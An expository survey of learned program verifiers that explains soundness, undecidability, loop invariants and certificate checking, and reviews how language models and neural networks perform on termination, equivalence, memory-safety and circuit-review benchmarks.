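# Learned program verifiers: replacing hand-designed verification algorithms with trained ones, and whether the result can be sound

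## What does a program verifier do, and what would it mean to learn one?

A program verifier is software that tries to prove that another program behaves as it should. Testing looks for failures by running a program on some inputs, while a verifier has to reason about every possible input, and there are usually far too many to try. People want such proofs most where a failure would do serious damage, so the test programs in the yearly International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) include Linux device drivers and an Intel security module as well as small puzzles.

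Experts have designed verifiers by hand for decades. Now that trained models can read and write code, researchers are letting them take over parts of the work, and in some designs all of it. This is difficult because people rely on a verifier not to accept faulty programs as correct, and training on examples produces a model that is only usually right.

A program's *state* at a given moment is the values of all its variables and the place in the code that execution has reached. A *run* is a sequence of states, and a *property* is a statement about all of a program's runs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists six properties that SV-COMP checks for C programs: the program never reaches a given function, it never misuses memory, it frees all its memory before ending, its signed arithmetic never overflows, its parallel parts never race for the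 same data, and it always ends.

A *verifier* takes a program and a property and returns "holds", "fails" or "unknown". It is *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". It is *complete* if it returns "holds" whenever the property holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines both terms the same way. Accepting a faulty program is a soundness error, and failing to accept a correct one is a completeness error, whether the verifier returns "fails" or "unknown".

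Smaragdakis (2016) pointed out that a dynamic analysis, which watches a program run, is typically called "sound" if it warns only of true bugs, while a static analysis, which reads the code, is called "sound" if it catches all bugs. These meanings are nearly opposite, and the static meaning is the one that matters for proofs.

### One loop, two proofs

Take this program, where n is an input that could be any integer, and assume that integers can grow without limit:

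```
x = 3;
while (x < n)
    x = x + 7;
assert x != 700;
```

With n = 20 the variable x runs through 3, 10, 17 and 24, the loop ends, and the assertion holds. That run is no evidence about n = 699. To cover every n at once, a verifier needs a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, a system in which language models propose invariants, use this assertion as their example and give the standard rule for such proofs. An invariant has to pass three conditions. "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" passes all of them:

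1. It is true at the start, because x is 3.
2. Each pass preserves it. If x leaves remainder 3, so does x + 7.
3. It is strong enough for the assertion. 700 is 7 times 100 and leaves remainder 0, so a number that leaves remainder 3 cannot be 700.

Nothing in the argument mentions n, which is why it covers every value of n.

The condition "x > 0" is a correct invariant, because it is true at the start and every pass preserves it. But it allows x to be 700, so it fails the third condition. Correct invariants are easy to find, as Wei and colleagues observe, since any condition that is always true is one. The difficulty is in finding one strong enough to meet the third condition as well.

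The assertion "x != 700" fails less obviously. It is true after every pass, and it implies itself, but it fails the second condition because a state with x = 693 satisfies it and one more pass makes x equal to 700. The program never reaches 693, but "x != 700" alone doesn't rule that state out, whereas the remainder condition does.

None of this shows that the loop ends. For that a verifier needs a *ranking function*, a quantity that falls with every pass and cannot fall forever. Here max(n − x, 0) works. A pass happens only when x < n, so the quantity is at least 1 beforehand, and adding 7 to x lowers it by 7 or takes it down to 0. With n = 20 it goes 17, 10, 3, 0. A whole number that is never negative cannot keep falling, so the loop stops for every n. (On a machine whose integers wrap around at a maximum, a large enough n would make x jump to a negative number. The remainder would change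 and n − x would go up, so neither proof would survive as written.)

The invariant and the ranking function are both *certificates*, which means that an exact, non-learned program called the *checker* can use them to confirm a verdict without repeating the search that found them.

### What no verifier can do

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. If such a procedure H existed, we could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and runs H to check whether p halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H cannot be correct for every program and input.

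Whether an assertion can fail is also undecidable. If we add `assert false` after the last line of a program that has no other assertions, the assertion fails exactly when the program reaches its end, so a procedure that could decide every assertion could also decide halting. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every question of the form "does the function this program computes have property X?", provided that at least one computable function has X and at least one lacks it (Valmari, 2013, *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*).

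No verifier can be sound, complete and certain to answer. If one were, it would answer "holds" whenever the property holds, because it is complete, and never when the property fails, because it is sound. Its answers would therefore decide the property, which Rice proved no procedure can do. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* notes that the one way around this is to assume the program's memory is finite, so that a tool can in principle explore all its states. Real software usually has far too many states to explore.

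It makes no difference whether a person wrote the procedure or gradient descent produced it, because a neural network with fixed weights is a program. A model that samples its answers is also a program once its random seed is fixed.

A verifier can easily meet any two of the three demands of soundness, completeness and always answering. A verifier that answers "unknown" to everything is sound and always answers. One that answers "holds" to everything is complete and always answers. To check whether a program without inputs halts, a verifier can run it and answer "holds" when it stops. This method is sound and complete, but it never answers if the program runs forever.

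Valmari argues that a halting tester can always be improved but never made complete. Suppose a tester answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether a program halts, and its "yes" and "no" answers are always correct. By Turing's proof, there is some program it cannot settle. Adding that program and its correct answer as a special case gives a better tester, but the proof applies to the new tester too, so this step can be repeated forever. Every tester therefore fails to settle infinitely many programs, although each program can be settled by some tester.

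A related observation of Valmari's applies to neural networks, which read inputs of limited length. For any size limit, some tester is right about every program up to that size, because there are finitely many such programs and a finite table can list the correct answers. So Rice's theorem does not rule out a network that makes no mistakes on programs short enough for it to read. But we have no way to know which table, or which setting of the weights, is the right one, and for a learned verifier this looks like a more pressing obstacle than Rice's theorem.

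A verifier that always answers "unknown" is trivially sound. The important question is whether a learned verifier can be both sound and useful, meaning that it answers "holds" in a reasonable time for a good share of the correct programs people actually write.

### Four things a model can learn

A model can replace the search heuristics inside a fixed verifier, generate the certificates, produce the verdict itself, or write the verification algorithm. Soundness depends on which part of the process the model's mistakes affect.

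Search heuristics are the mildest case. Many verifiers translate problems into large formulas over true-or-false variables and pass them to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment makes the formula true. The solver picks a variable, tries one value, simplifies the formula, and tries the other value if the first fails. The order in which it picks variables can greatly affect the running time. Tönshoff and Grohe (2025), in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, trained a neural network that reads the formula once and gives each variable a positive weight and a value to try first. The solver multiplies its score for each variable by that weight. Training rewarded the network when the solver needed fewer decisions, and in some cases the guided solver ran more than twice as fast.

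In *SAT-ACT*, Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) train a network to rank the individual decisions a solver could make next. To get the training rankings, they freeze the solver in some state, run it onwards several times with a different next decision each time, and compare how the runs turned out. If the measures of effort disagree about two decisions, they leave that pair unranked.

In both systems, the solver keeps its own rules for when it may declare a formula unsatisfiable, and the network cannot change them. A bad pick by the network slows the solver down. Under a time limit, this can turn a "holds" into an "unknown", which is a completeness error, not a soundness error.

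With learned certificates, a model proposes a certificate and a checker decides whether to accept it, a design known as *generate-and-check*. In Quokka, a language model proposes an invariant, and a conventional verifier checks whether the invariant is true on every run and whether the assertion holds if the invariant is assumed. If the model proposes "x < 700" for the loop above, the assertion follows at once, but x goes past 700 when n = 1000, so the proposal fails the first check and the outcome is "unknown". The proposal "x > 0" passes the first check, but the conventional verifier still has to find nearly the whole proof by itself.

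The design gets around Rice's theorem because finding a proof and checking one are different problems. No procedure finds a proof for every correct program, but checking a given proof against fixed rules is decidable, as *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out. An invariant is slightly less than a full proof, because the checker still has to settle the three conditions and may be unable to if the arithmetic is difficult. As long as the checker is correct, a mistake by the model leads only to a rejected proposal. *SLED-IFV* (2026), which applies the design to whether secrets can leak through a hardware circuit, notes that a wrong proposal can waste time or trigger another round but cannot become an accepted proof without passing the solver's checks.

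The most direct option is the *learned verdict*, where the model's yes or no is final. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave language models C programs from SV-COMP and asked whether each one terminates, does not terminate, or is undetermined. When a model answered that a program can run forever, it also had to describe an endless path through the code, which a separate tool checked. It did not have to prove an answer of "terminates", although soundness depends on that answer. A wrong "terminates" is discovered only when the program hangs in use or in an experiment where the right answer is already known. Neural networks that decide SAT problems outright have the same problem, and *MILP-SAT-GNN* (2025), which presents one, calls soundness and completeness "particularly difficult in learned settings". It guarantees that such a network can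 approximate the right answers arbitrarily closely on a finite dataset.

One reason to accept an unchecked verdict is that sometimes there is nothing to check it against. *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of code that calls a third-party parser whose source is unavailable. Judging whether the call is safe means relying on documentation and security advisories, which no exact checker reads.

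Finally, a model can write the verification algorithm. The result is ordinary code that can run without the model. Many hand-written verifiers use *abstract interpretation*, which tracks a simplified description that covers all reachable states and perhaps some unreachable ones. For the loop above, a verifier could track only the range of x. It starts with the range from 3 to 3, and the rule for `x = x + 7` moves both ends up by 7. Merging the results of all passes through the loop gives "3 or more", which includes 700, so the verifier should answer "unknown". In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), language models write such rules for verifiers of neural networks. When a candidate fails a set of checkers, another model repairs it until it passes.

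A mistake in such a rule is a bug in the verifier, and it affects every program that uses the rule. Suppose the model's rule for adding 7 moved only the lower end of the range. The first pass would turn "3 to 3" into "10 to 3", which contains no numbers, and the verifier would conclude that no run completes a pass. It would then answer "holds" for `x != 700`, which happens to be correct, and also for `x != 10`, which is false when n = 10. A test on the original assertion would not reveal the bug. But the rule is short and fixed, so someone can try to prove it sound once, for all programs.

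### Every input, or most inputs

A sound verifier never wrongly accepts a program. A verifier that wrongly accepts one program in a thousand on a benchmark is therefore unsound, not 99.9 percent sound. Its error rate applies only to programs like those in the benchmark, and may be quite different on next year's programs or on programs written to fool it.

Scoring rules can blur the difference between a sound verifier and one that is usually right. SV-COMP gives 2 points for a correct "holds" and deducts 32 for a wrong one, compared with 16 for a false alarm. Sultan and colleagues count 2,328 termination tasks in the 2025 edition, of which 65.6 percent terminate, so a tool that always answered "terminates" would be right about two times in three and still lose nearly ten points per task on average, before the competition's weighting by category. But since "unknown" scores zero, answering "holds"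 raises a tool's expected score whenever the tool is more than about 94 percent sure (32 divided by 34). A tool that maximises its score will therefore accept some faulty programs, which a sound tool must never do.

A low error rate can also reflect the distribution of test programs more than the verifier's ability. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied one standard kind of Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves a head along a tape. They proved that a fast procedure can determine whether a program halts for almost all programs, and that the share it settles approaches 100 percent as the number of internal states grows. A large random program keeps entering states it has not used before, so its head moves left and right as if by coin flips. On a tape with a left edge, the head almost surely falls off before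 the program reuses a state. The proof does not work for a tape that is endless in both directions.

Valmari calls this kind of anomaly "stealing the result" and deliberately constructs an example, a variant of C++ in which a program runs normally only if the first half of its text is blank space, and otherwise halts immediately. Programs without that much padding soon outnumber the rest, so a tester that answers "yes" for them and "I don't know" for the padded ones fails on a vanishing share of programs, yet it settles none of the programs people care about. By contrast, in languages that let a program carry densely packed raw data at its end, every "I don't know" tester eventually leaves at least a fixed positive share of programs unsettled, and that share is the same for all testers.

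Many hand-written verifiers are also unsound. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto in Communications of the ACM, reports that its authors know of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that does not make unsound choices on purpose. For example, a JavaScript analyser may treat `eval`, which runs text as code, as if it did nothing, because modelling everything it might do would make the results too vague to use. The manifesto calls such tools "soundy". Their deliberate gaps can be listed, so a user can search a program for `eval` and know whether the result applies. A learned verifier comes with no such list for its errors, and that seems a more important difference than the number of errors.

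A verifier's guarantee can also fall between strict soundness and no guarantee at all. *Sciduction* (2012) allows a verifier to be "probabilistically sound", meaning sound with high probability, though the value of this guarantee depends entirely on what the probability ranges over. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that a learner held to strict soundness while learning, so that it may never accept a wrong item, can be forced to make exponentially more mistakes overall than one allowed both to accept wrong items and to reject correct ones.

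A single system can use both standards, though. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, a design by Amit and colleagues in which a trained model must convince a fixed, hand-specified verifier that each of its answers is correct. The verifier must be sound against every possible prover, however it was trained. Only the model's success at convincing the verifier is averaged over a distribution of inputs, so a badly trained model makes the system less useful but doesn't affect its soundness.

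## How often are models right when they give the verdict themselves?

No checker confirms a learned verdict, so its value depends on how often the model is right and which kind of mistake it makes. In recent tests, the best models gave the right verdict on well over 90% of programs, but they still accepted some faulty ones and often could not produce valid evidence for their correct verdicts.

### Two tests from November 2026

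Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five models pairs of programs and asked whether the two programs in each pair always behave the same way. A programmer faces this question after using a model to speed up old code. The programs were written in two small languages designed for the test. One has unfamiliar symbols, and the other also inverts the conditions of loops and branches, so familiarity with ordinary code was little help.

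The models were right in 906 of 1,000 cases when they could answer freely, but only 564 first attempts passed when they had to write a proof that software could check. A model's accuracy on verdicts did not predict how often its proofs passed. Qwen3.8-27B gave the right verdict on 97 percent of the pairs, but only 40 percent of its proofs passed, compared with 94 percent for GPT-6.1-Sol. Even an accepted proof could contain little of the model's own reasoning, because models were allowed to leave steps to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers and similar data can be satisfied. In 50 of its 80 accepted proofs, Qwen left all the reasoning to the solver.

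The figure of 906 does not measure soundness, because all 200 pairs were equivalent. A program that always printed "equivalent" would have scored 100 percent, and every mistake the models made was a completeness error. In another part of the experiment, which does bear on soundness, Wang and colleagues took single claims from the models' proofs, asked the same model whether each claim was true, and compared its answers with the solver's. The two agreed on 98.8 percent of the claims, but most of the claims were true, which makes agreement easy. The models accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver refuted, or 6.6 percent.

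A right verdict can also rest on a false argument. One pair of programs draws a row of pixels. The original resets x and y to zero at the end of each pixel, and the optimised version resets them at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the correct verdict that the programs are equivalent, but its argument relied on the false claim that x and y are the same in both programs every time the outer loop begins. In a run that Wang and colleagues traced by hand, x was 0 in the original and 5 in the optimised version when the second pixel began. The difference is harmless because the optimised version resets both variables right afterwards. When Opus had to write a checkable proof, it produced a correct invariant that treats the moment between two pixels separately.

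To measure both kinds of error, a test needs faulty items as well as correct ones. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, collected 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Both modules in a pair implement the same specification, but one passes its simulation tests and the other fails them. Twelve models each saw one module at a time and had to judge it without running it. Eleven of them accepted at most 3.5 percent of the buggy modules. Their rejections of correct modules varied far more, from 2 percent to 59 percent. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 97 percent of all modules correctly and accepted 4 buggy ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted none, but it rejected 13 percent of the correct ones. (Zero misses in 114 is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true miss rate of about 2.6 percent on modules of the same kind.)

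These rates depend heavily on where the bugs come from. Most of the bugs in the benchmark are real mistakes by code-writing models. On 42 of the same designs, Mahmud also tested the usual substitute for real bugs, a correct module with one small change. The reviewing models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, so a test with only artificial bugs would have made the miss rate look about a third as high. Labelling errors can also distort the rates. Six modules labelled buggy turned out to be correct and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Before Mahmud removed them, they accounted for half of the apparent misses. The modules labelled correct have only passed their tests, so some of them may contain undiscovered bugs.

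The answer format also mattered. The standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, and in 15 responses a model gave its verdict, worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. Asking for the reason first and telling the model to trace the signals step by step raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70 to 86 percent.

### From one bit per formula to whole programs

Researchers tried to learn verdicts directly before today's language models existed. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained a network called NeuroSAT to tell whether a logical formula over true-or-false variables can be satisfied. Such a formula is a list of clauses, each joining a few variables or negated variables with "or". NeuroSAT treats the formula as a graph with a node for every variable, negated variable and clause. Neighbouring nodes exchange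 vectors of numbers over many rounds. The network then scores each variable and negated variable, and the average score gives the answer.

NeuroSAT learned from formulas labeled only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The formulas came in random pairs that were identical except that negating a variable in one place made the unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, so crude statistics could not tell them apart. On new formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT was right 85 percent of the time, with 96 percent accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas and 73 percent on satisfiable ones.

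When NeuroSAT answers "satisfiable", its vectors for the variables usually fall into two clusters. Setting the variables in one cluster to true and those in the other to false, or the reverse, usually satisfies the formula. This worked for 70 percent of the satisfiable formulas in the test, and anyone can check such an assignment by substituting it into the formula. The answer "unsatisfiable" comes with no evidence and means only that the network has not found a solution yet. NeuroSAT never gives this answer with high confidence.

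Verification depends on the "unsatisfiable" answer, which NeuroSAT gives without support. A verifier typically builds a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some run of the program breaks the property, so "unsatisfiable" means the property holds. On a test set with equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, NeuroSAT answers "unsatisfiable" for 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas but also for 27% of the satisfiable ones, so more than a fifth of its "unsatisfiable" answers are wrong.

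Selsam and colleagues also trained the same architecture on formulas where they had planted a small contradiction in each unsatisfiable one. This version, NeuroUNSAT, scored 100 percent on its test set, and in 98 percent of cases its internal values showed which variables were in the contradiction. But the researchers used only three different contradictions, and as far as they could tell, the network had memorised these rather than learned a general way to prove formulas unsatisfiable.

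Four years later, Alon and David applied a similar kind of network to whole programs in *Using Graph Neural Networks for Program Termination* (2022). Earlier work had trained networks as ranking functions and used a solver to check them. Alon and David gave up the guarantee that this check provides because they wanted an estimate that would help a programmer find the bug behind a hanging program. Their network reads a program's syntax tree and outputs how likely the program is to terminate. Another network marks the loop most likely to run forever.

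Because few programs come with a known answer, they generated 950 C programs and labelled them by *fuzzing*, which means running each program on many generated inputs. If any input hit a time limit, they labelled the program non-terminating. These labels can be wrong. A slow program that would eventually stop may be labelled non-terminating, and a program that hangs only on a rare input may be labelled terminating. The second mistake is worse for soundness because it teaches the network to accept programs that can hang.

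They then tested the network on 249 programs from SV-COMP and 150 from another competition. The better of their two designs had an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 and 0.91. This is the chance of ranking a random terminating program above a random non-terminating one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The ranking is good, but giving a verdict also requires a threshold, and any threshold that accepts a useful share of terminating programs is likely to accept some non-terminating ones.

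The later tests described here use general language models, which read the source code as text and need no labelled programs for the task.

### Termination: competitive scores, few valid witnesses

Sultan and colleagues compared such models with conventional verifiers on the 2,328 termination tasks of SV-COMP 2025. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open-weight models, CWM and Qwen3-32B, all in reasoning mode, as well as GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model. They gave every model the same prompt and tuned neither the prompt nor the models for the task. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

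A model had to supply a *witness* with each "non-terminating" verdict. The witness was a graph whose nodes are program states and whose edges are steps between them, with a cycle that the program can supposedly follow forever. UAutomizer, one of the conventional verifiers, then used an SMT solver to check whether the program can take that path.

The same model can give different answers to the same question, so Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers per program. In one setting, they picked one answer at random. In the other, they drew ten, ignored any "unknown" answers, and kept the verdict if the rest agreed. Otherwise, they recorded "unknown". They repeated both procedures 100 times and averaged the scores.

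| Model | Score with voting | "Unknown" with voting | F1, terminating / non-terminating (single answer) | Valid witnesses among correct "non-terminating" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 3% | 0.98 / 0.97 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 8% | 0.98 / 0.96 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 22% | 0.91 / 0.80 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 23% | 0.90 / 0.78 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 30% | 0.73 / 0.49 | 27.3% |

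Only PROTON, the winner of the category, scored higher than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. CWM scored just below UAutomizer, which took second place in the category. Voting greatly raised the scores of the weaker models, taking Qwen3-32B from 225 points to 2,895 and GPT-4o from −5,145 to 546. It also lowered most models' F1 scores, because "unknown" counts as a mistake in F1 but not in the competition. (F1 combines the share of a model's answers of one kind that are correct with the share of programs of that kind that it finds. Its maximum is 1.)

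Soundness depends on how many non-terminating programs a model calls terminating, which we can estimate from the witness results. GPT-5 supplied a valid witness for 40.7 percent of all non-terminating programs and for 41.4 percent of those it judged correctly, so it must have judged about 98 percent of the non-terminating programs correctly. It answered "terminates" or "unknown" for the rest, about 14 of roughly 800 programs. This error rate is low, but a sound verifier can't call any of those programs terminating.

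The models were much worse at producing witnesses than verdicts. Even for the best models, UAutomizer accepted the witnesses for fewer than half of the correct "non-terminating" answers. Most of the rejected witness graphs were well formed but described a path that UAutomizer did not accept as a real infinite run. Bad formatting was rarely the reason for rejection, and GPT-5 made no formatting errors.

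The witness format may be part of the difficulty. Sultan and colleagues tried a simpler one, in which the model writes a condition on the inputs, such as "x < 0 and y = 0", that holds exactly when the program runs forever. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this right 87 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the graph. On 40 programs whose conditions involve products and squares, it was right 77 percent of the time. There it mostly erred by forgetting restrictions on the inputs or by covering only some of the inputs that make the program run forever. The researchers scored these answers against correct conditions that a person had written in advance, which a verifier would not have for a new program.

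Scores fell as programs got longer. GPT-5's errors were concentrated in multithreaded programs, and it made almost none on loops, arrays and recursion. The SV-COMP programs are public, so the models may have been trained on them and their answers. Sultan and colleagues think memorization is unlikely to explain the scores, partly because renaming the functions and variables did not change the results. This is decent evidence, but renaming leaves a program's structure intact, and they left tests with deeper rewrites to future work.

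### What the scoring rule rewards

A high score in this competition is not evidence of soundness, because the scoring rule rewards well-judged risks. If a tool answers that a program terminates, and that answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is 2p − 32(1 − p) points. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above about 94.1 percent, a threshold at which one answer in 17 is wrong.

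A correct answer of "non-terminating" earns 1 point only if the validator accepts the witness, and a wrong one loses 16. If the tool is right with probability q and its witness then passes with probability v, answering raises the expected score when qv > 16(1 − q), which means q > 16/(16 + v). The threshold is 94.1 percent, as before, if the witnesses always pass, but it rises to 97.5 percent at GPT-5's witness pass rate of 41.4 percent.

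An unsound tool can outscore a sound one. If a sound tool answers "unknown" on 210 programs, of which 200 terminate and 10 do not, an unsound tool that answers "terminates" on all of them gains 400 points for the 200 correct answers and loses 320 for the 10 wrong ones, so it finishes 80 points ahead.

Before the competition's weighting by category, nearly 80 percent of the available points also come from "terminates" answers, which nobody checks and for which the models gave no evidence. About 1,527 of the 2,328 tasks terminate, so a perfect tool would earn 3,054 points from them, at two points each, and 801 from the others, at one point each.

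Voting estimates p. If ten samples agree, the model is probably more than 94 percent likely to be right, and the large gains for Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o suggest that disagreement between samples reveals many of their mistakes. Voting cannot reveal a mistake the model makes every time. If a model misjudges a program in 95 percent of its samples, ten samples will agree on the wrong answer about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Such repeated mistakes seem to be common in hardware review. Mahmud drew five answers per module from three models and took the majority. More than nine in ten modules got five identical answers, and accuracy did not improve.

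Conventional verifiers can also give unproven verdicts. According to Sultan and colleagues, PROTON, the winner that the models were competing with, finds non-terminating programs by a sound method but falls back on "high-confidence" checks to decide that a program terminates, so its "terminates" verdict is not always a proof. However, *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) reports that CPV, a verifier that translates C programs into circuits, solved the second-largest number of SV-COMP termination tasks and gave no incorrect results. It was better at finding non-termination than at proving termination. A clean benchmark record doesn't prove that CPV is sound, but people can at least examine its method.

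### Memory safety: a verdict for every program

For memory safety, the models look worse next to conventional tools. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, built NLForge, which copies the structure of a conventional verifier but leaves all the reasoning to a language model. A typical memory error is using a block of memory after the program has released it, and the release may happen in a different function from the use. NLForge therefore starts with the functions that call no others and works upwards. For each function, the model writes short summaries of what memory the function allocates, releases and initialises, and what its callers must guarantee, for example that "p must not have been previously freed". When the model reaches a calling function, it sees these summaries instead of the full code of every function below. In a final pass, the model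 checks each function on the assumption that its callers provide the required guarantees.

Li and Song ran NLForge on 2,786 tasks from SV-COMP 2026, covering invalid memory access, memory leaks and integer overflow. They took the conventional tools' results from the official competition reports.

| Tool | Missed bugs | False alarms | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLForge with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 354 | 0 |
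| NLForge with GPT-5.4 | 165 | 230 | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 0 | 0 | 247 |
| Symbiotic | 2 | 0 | 301 |
| UAutomizer | 0 | 0 | 895 |

(The paper defines a "positive" in one place as a program that satisfies the property. If that were right, the first two columns would swap, and Sonnet would have accepted 354 faulty programs. But its scoring formula and its discussion both treat a positive as a bug found, so the table follows that reading.)

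The models never answered "unknown", while CPAchecker left 9 percent of the tasks open and made no mistakes on the rest. NLForge with Sonnet raised a false alarm on 23 percent of the correct programs. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms but accepted 13 percent of the faulty programs. Under the competition's scoring rule, without weighting, CPAchecker would get about 3,900 points, Sonnet about −2,200 and GPT-5.4 about −5,300. A tool that answered "unknown" to every task would get zero, which is more than either model.

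Sonnet's "holds" answers were much more accurate than its total score suggests. Only 4 of the 1,170 were wrong, so if a user counted its alarms as "unknown", its score would be about 2,200. That makes it quite useful for deciding which code to inspect first. But without a checker or a known right answer, the user can't tell which 4 are wrong.

To see whether the summaries helped, Li and Song also gave three models the whole program in one prompt and compared the results on a slightly smaller set of tasks. With summaries, Qwen3.5-27B missed 97 bugs instead of 218, but its false alarms rose from 106 to 277. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed more bugs with summaries, 113 instead of 65, but raised fewer false alarms. Sonnet missed 6 instead of 18, again with more false alarms. So the summaries mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. They did help all three models find bugs in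 the control-flow tasks, many of which come from real software such as device drivers. One risk is that a summary is itself an unchecked verdict. If it omits the fact that a function releases a pointer, every later judgement that relies on the summary will be based on that mistake.

### Adding structure to a model's judgement

In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini models about a loop that runs while `str[i] != 0 && i < len`. The code reads `str[i]` before it compares `i` with the length, so a starting position beyond the end of the text causes a read outside the array. In several runs the model wrongly answered that the comparison makes the access safe. In another case it assumed from the names of two library functions, `has_value` and `IsEmpty`, that they always return opposite results, and it still misjudged the programs after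 being given the definitions.

Their remedy was to check the model's argument. A model translates its explanation into logical facts and rules, and an exact program tests whether the required conclusion follows from them. On 20 questions about program equivalence, this check caught 6 of the model's 8 wrong judgements. On 20 bugs involving uninitialised variables, it validated 13 explanations. Sistla and colleagues did not check whether the extracted facts are true of the code, which they left to future work. A valid argument from a false premise can therefore pass, so the method catches some wrong verdicts but does not make the rest sound.

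Agentic Interpretation, Mitchell and Wang's proposal for code whose safety depends on documents as well as source text, organises the model's judgements so that a person can inspect them, but does not try to check the argument. It splits an analyst's question into small claims, each attached to a part of the program, and the model looks for evidence for and against each claim. The framework records the strength of the evidence on each side as a pair of values, each of which can be absent, weak or strong. These pairs form a *lattice*, an ordered set in which any two values have a least value above both. When the model judges a claim again, the framework keeps the stronger of the old and new values on each side. If the pair changes, it queues related claims to be judged again.

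In the framework's worked example, a program reads payment requests with a third-party parser, checks a signature and sends the money. A broad look at the parser's documentation gives weak evidence that the parser is safe. The model then finds that the payment code never validates the fields it uses, which makes the parser's behaviour critical, so the parser goes back in the queue with a narrower question. This time the model finds a security advisory (invented for the example) about that same weakness. After twelve steps nothing changes any more, and the framework has recorded strong evidence against the claim that the program is safe.

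Mitchell and Wang prove that such a process always ends. A pair can rise at most four times, twice on each side, so the seven claims in the example allow at most 28 rises. Each rise adds a limited number of entries to the queue, so the queue eventually empties. The proof assumes that the number of claims is limited, that nobody withdraws a claim, that pairs never go down, and that every call to the model returns an answer.

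This argument does not show that the judgements are true. The process would finish just as reliably if the model recorded strong support for every false claim. The final result can also depend on the order in which the model examines the claims, because its answers depend on its earlier inputs. In conventional analyses of this type, the order usually affects only the running time. The proof needs the rule that pairs never go down, but this rule also makes mistakes permanent. If the model records strong support and later evidence shows that the original evidence was about a different version of the library, the entry stays. Mitchell and Wang suggest allowing a limited number of corrections, or restarting the process in rounds.

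They also consider how to combine model judgements with results from exact tools without presenting a guess as a proof. Suppose a model's unsupported opinion counts as strong evidence for a claim, and a verifier contributes weak but checked evidence for it. Taking the higher strength and the higher level of trust would label the evidence "strong and checked", which neither source established. They propose recording the strongest evidence at each level of trust separately, so that a user can discard everything that depends only on the model's opinion. They have not yet implemented or tested the framework, so its error rate is unknown.

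## Can soundness be learned from examples?

A clean test record limits how often a verifier can be wrong, but it cannot show that it is never wrong. Suppose a verifier errs on a share p of the programs it will meet, and we test it on n programs drawn independently from the same source. It passes every test with probability (1 − p)^n. With 95 percent confidence, we can rule out every p that would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The largest p that remains is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for medical trials in which no patient has had a particular complication. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the formula is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended 3/n to surgeons for any n above 30.

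A verifier that got all 2,328 termination tasks of SV-COMP 2025 right could therefore still make about 1,300 errors per million programs. The possible rate is higher for soundness errors, because only the roughly 800 non-terminating tasks in the set that Sultan and colleagues used can expose a wrong "terminates". A verifier that got all of those right could still accept about 3,700 of every million non-terminating programs. Lowering this to one in a million would take three million test programs known not to terminate, and no mistakes on any of them. Butler and Finelli at NASA similarly argued, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that the standard statistical methods for testing such software would need far more tests than anyone could run.

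Even these limits hold only for programs like those in the test, and the SV-COMP tasks are not a random sample of the programs a user will submit. For example, a verifier that mishandles recursion can pass on any number of test programs that don't use recursion.

The 3/n rule also assumes that we chose the verifier before testing it. Training instead searches a huge number of possible verifiers for one that does well on the examples, so that verifier's success may be partly luck. The more verifiers training can choose from, the more examples we need to rule out luck.

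### Choosing from many candidates

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) works out how many examples this takes. A learner uses examples to pick a verifier from a class H of candidates. H might contain, for instance, one verifier for each setting of a network's weights. Each candidate reads a problem and a *reasoning trace*, which is a proposed solution in steps, and judges whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. It accepts the trace if it accepts every step, and otherwise it marks the first step it rejects as the first fault.

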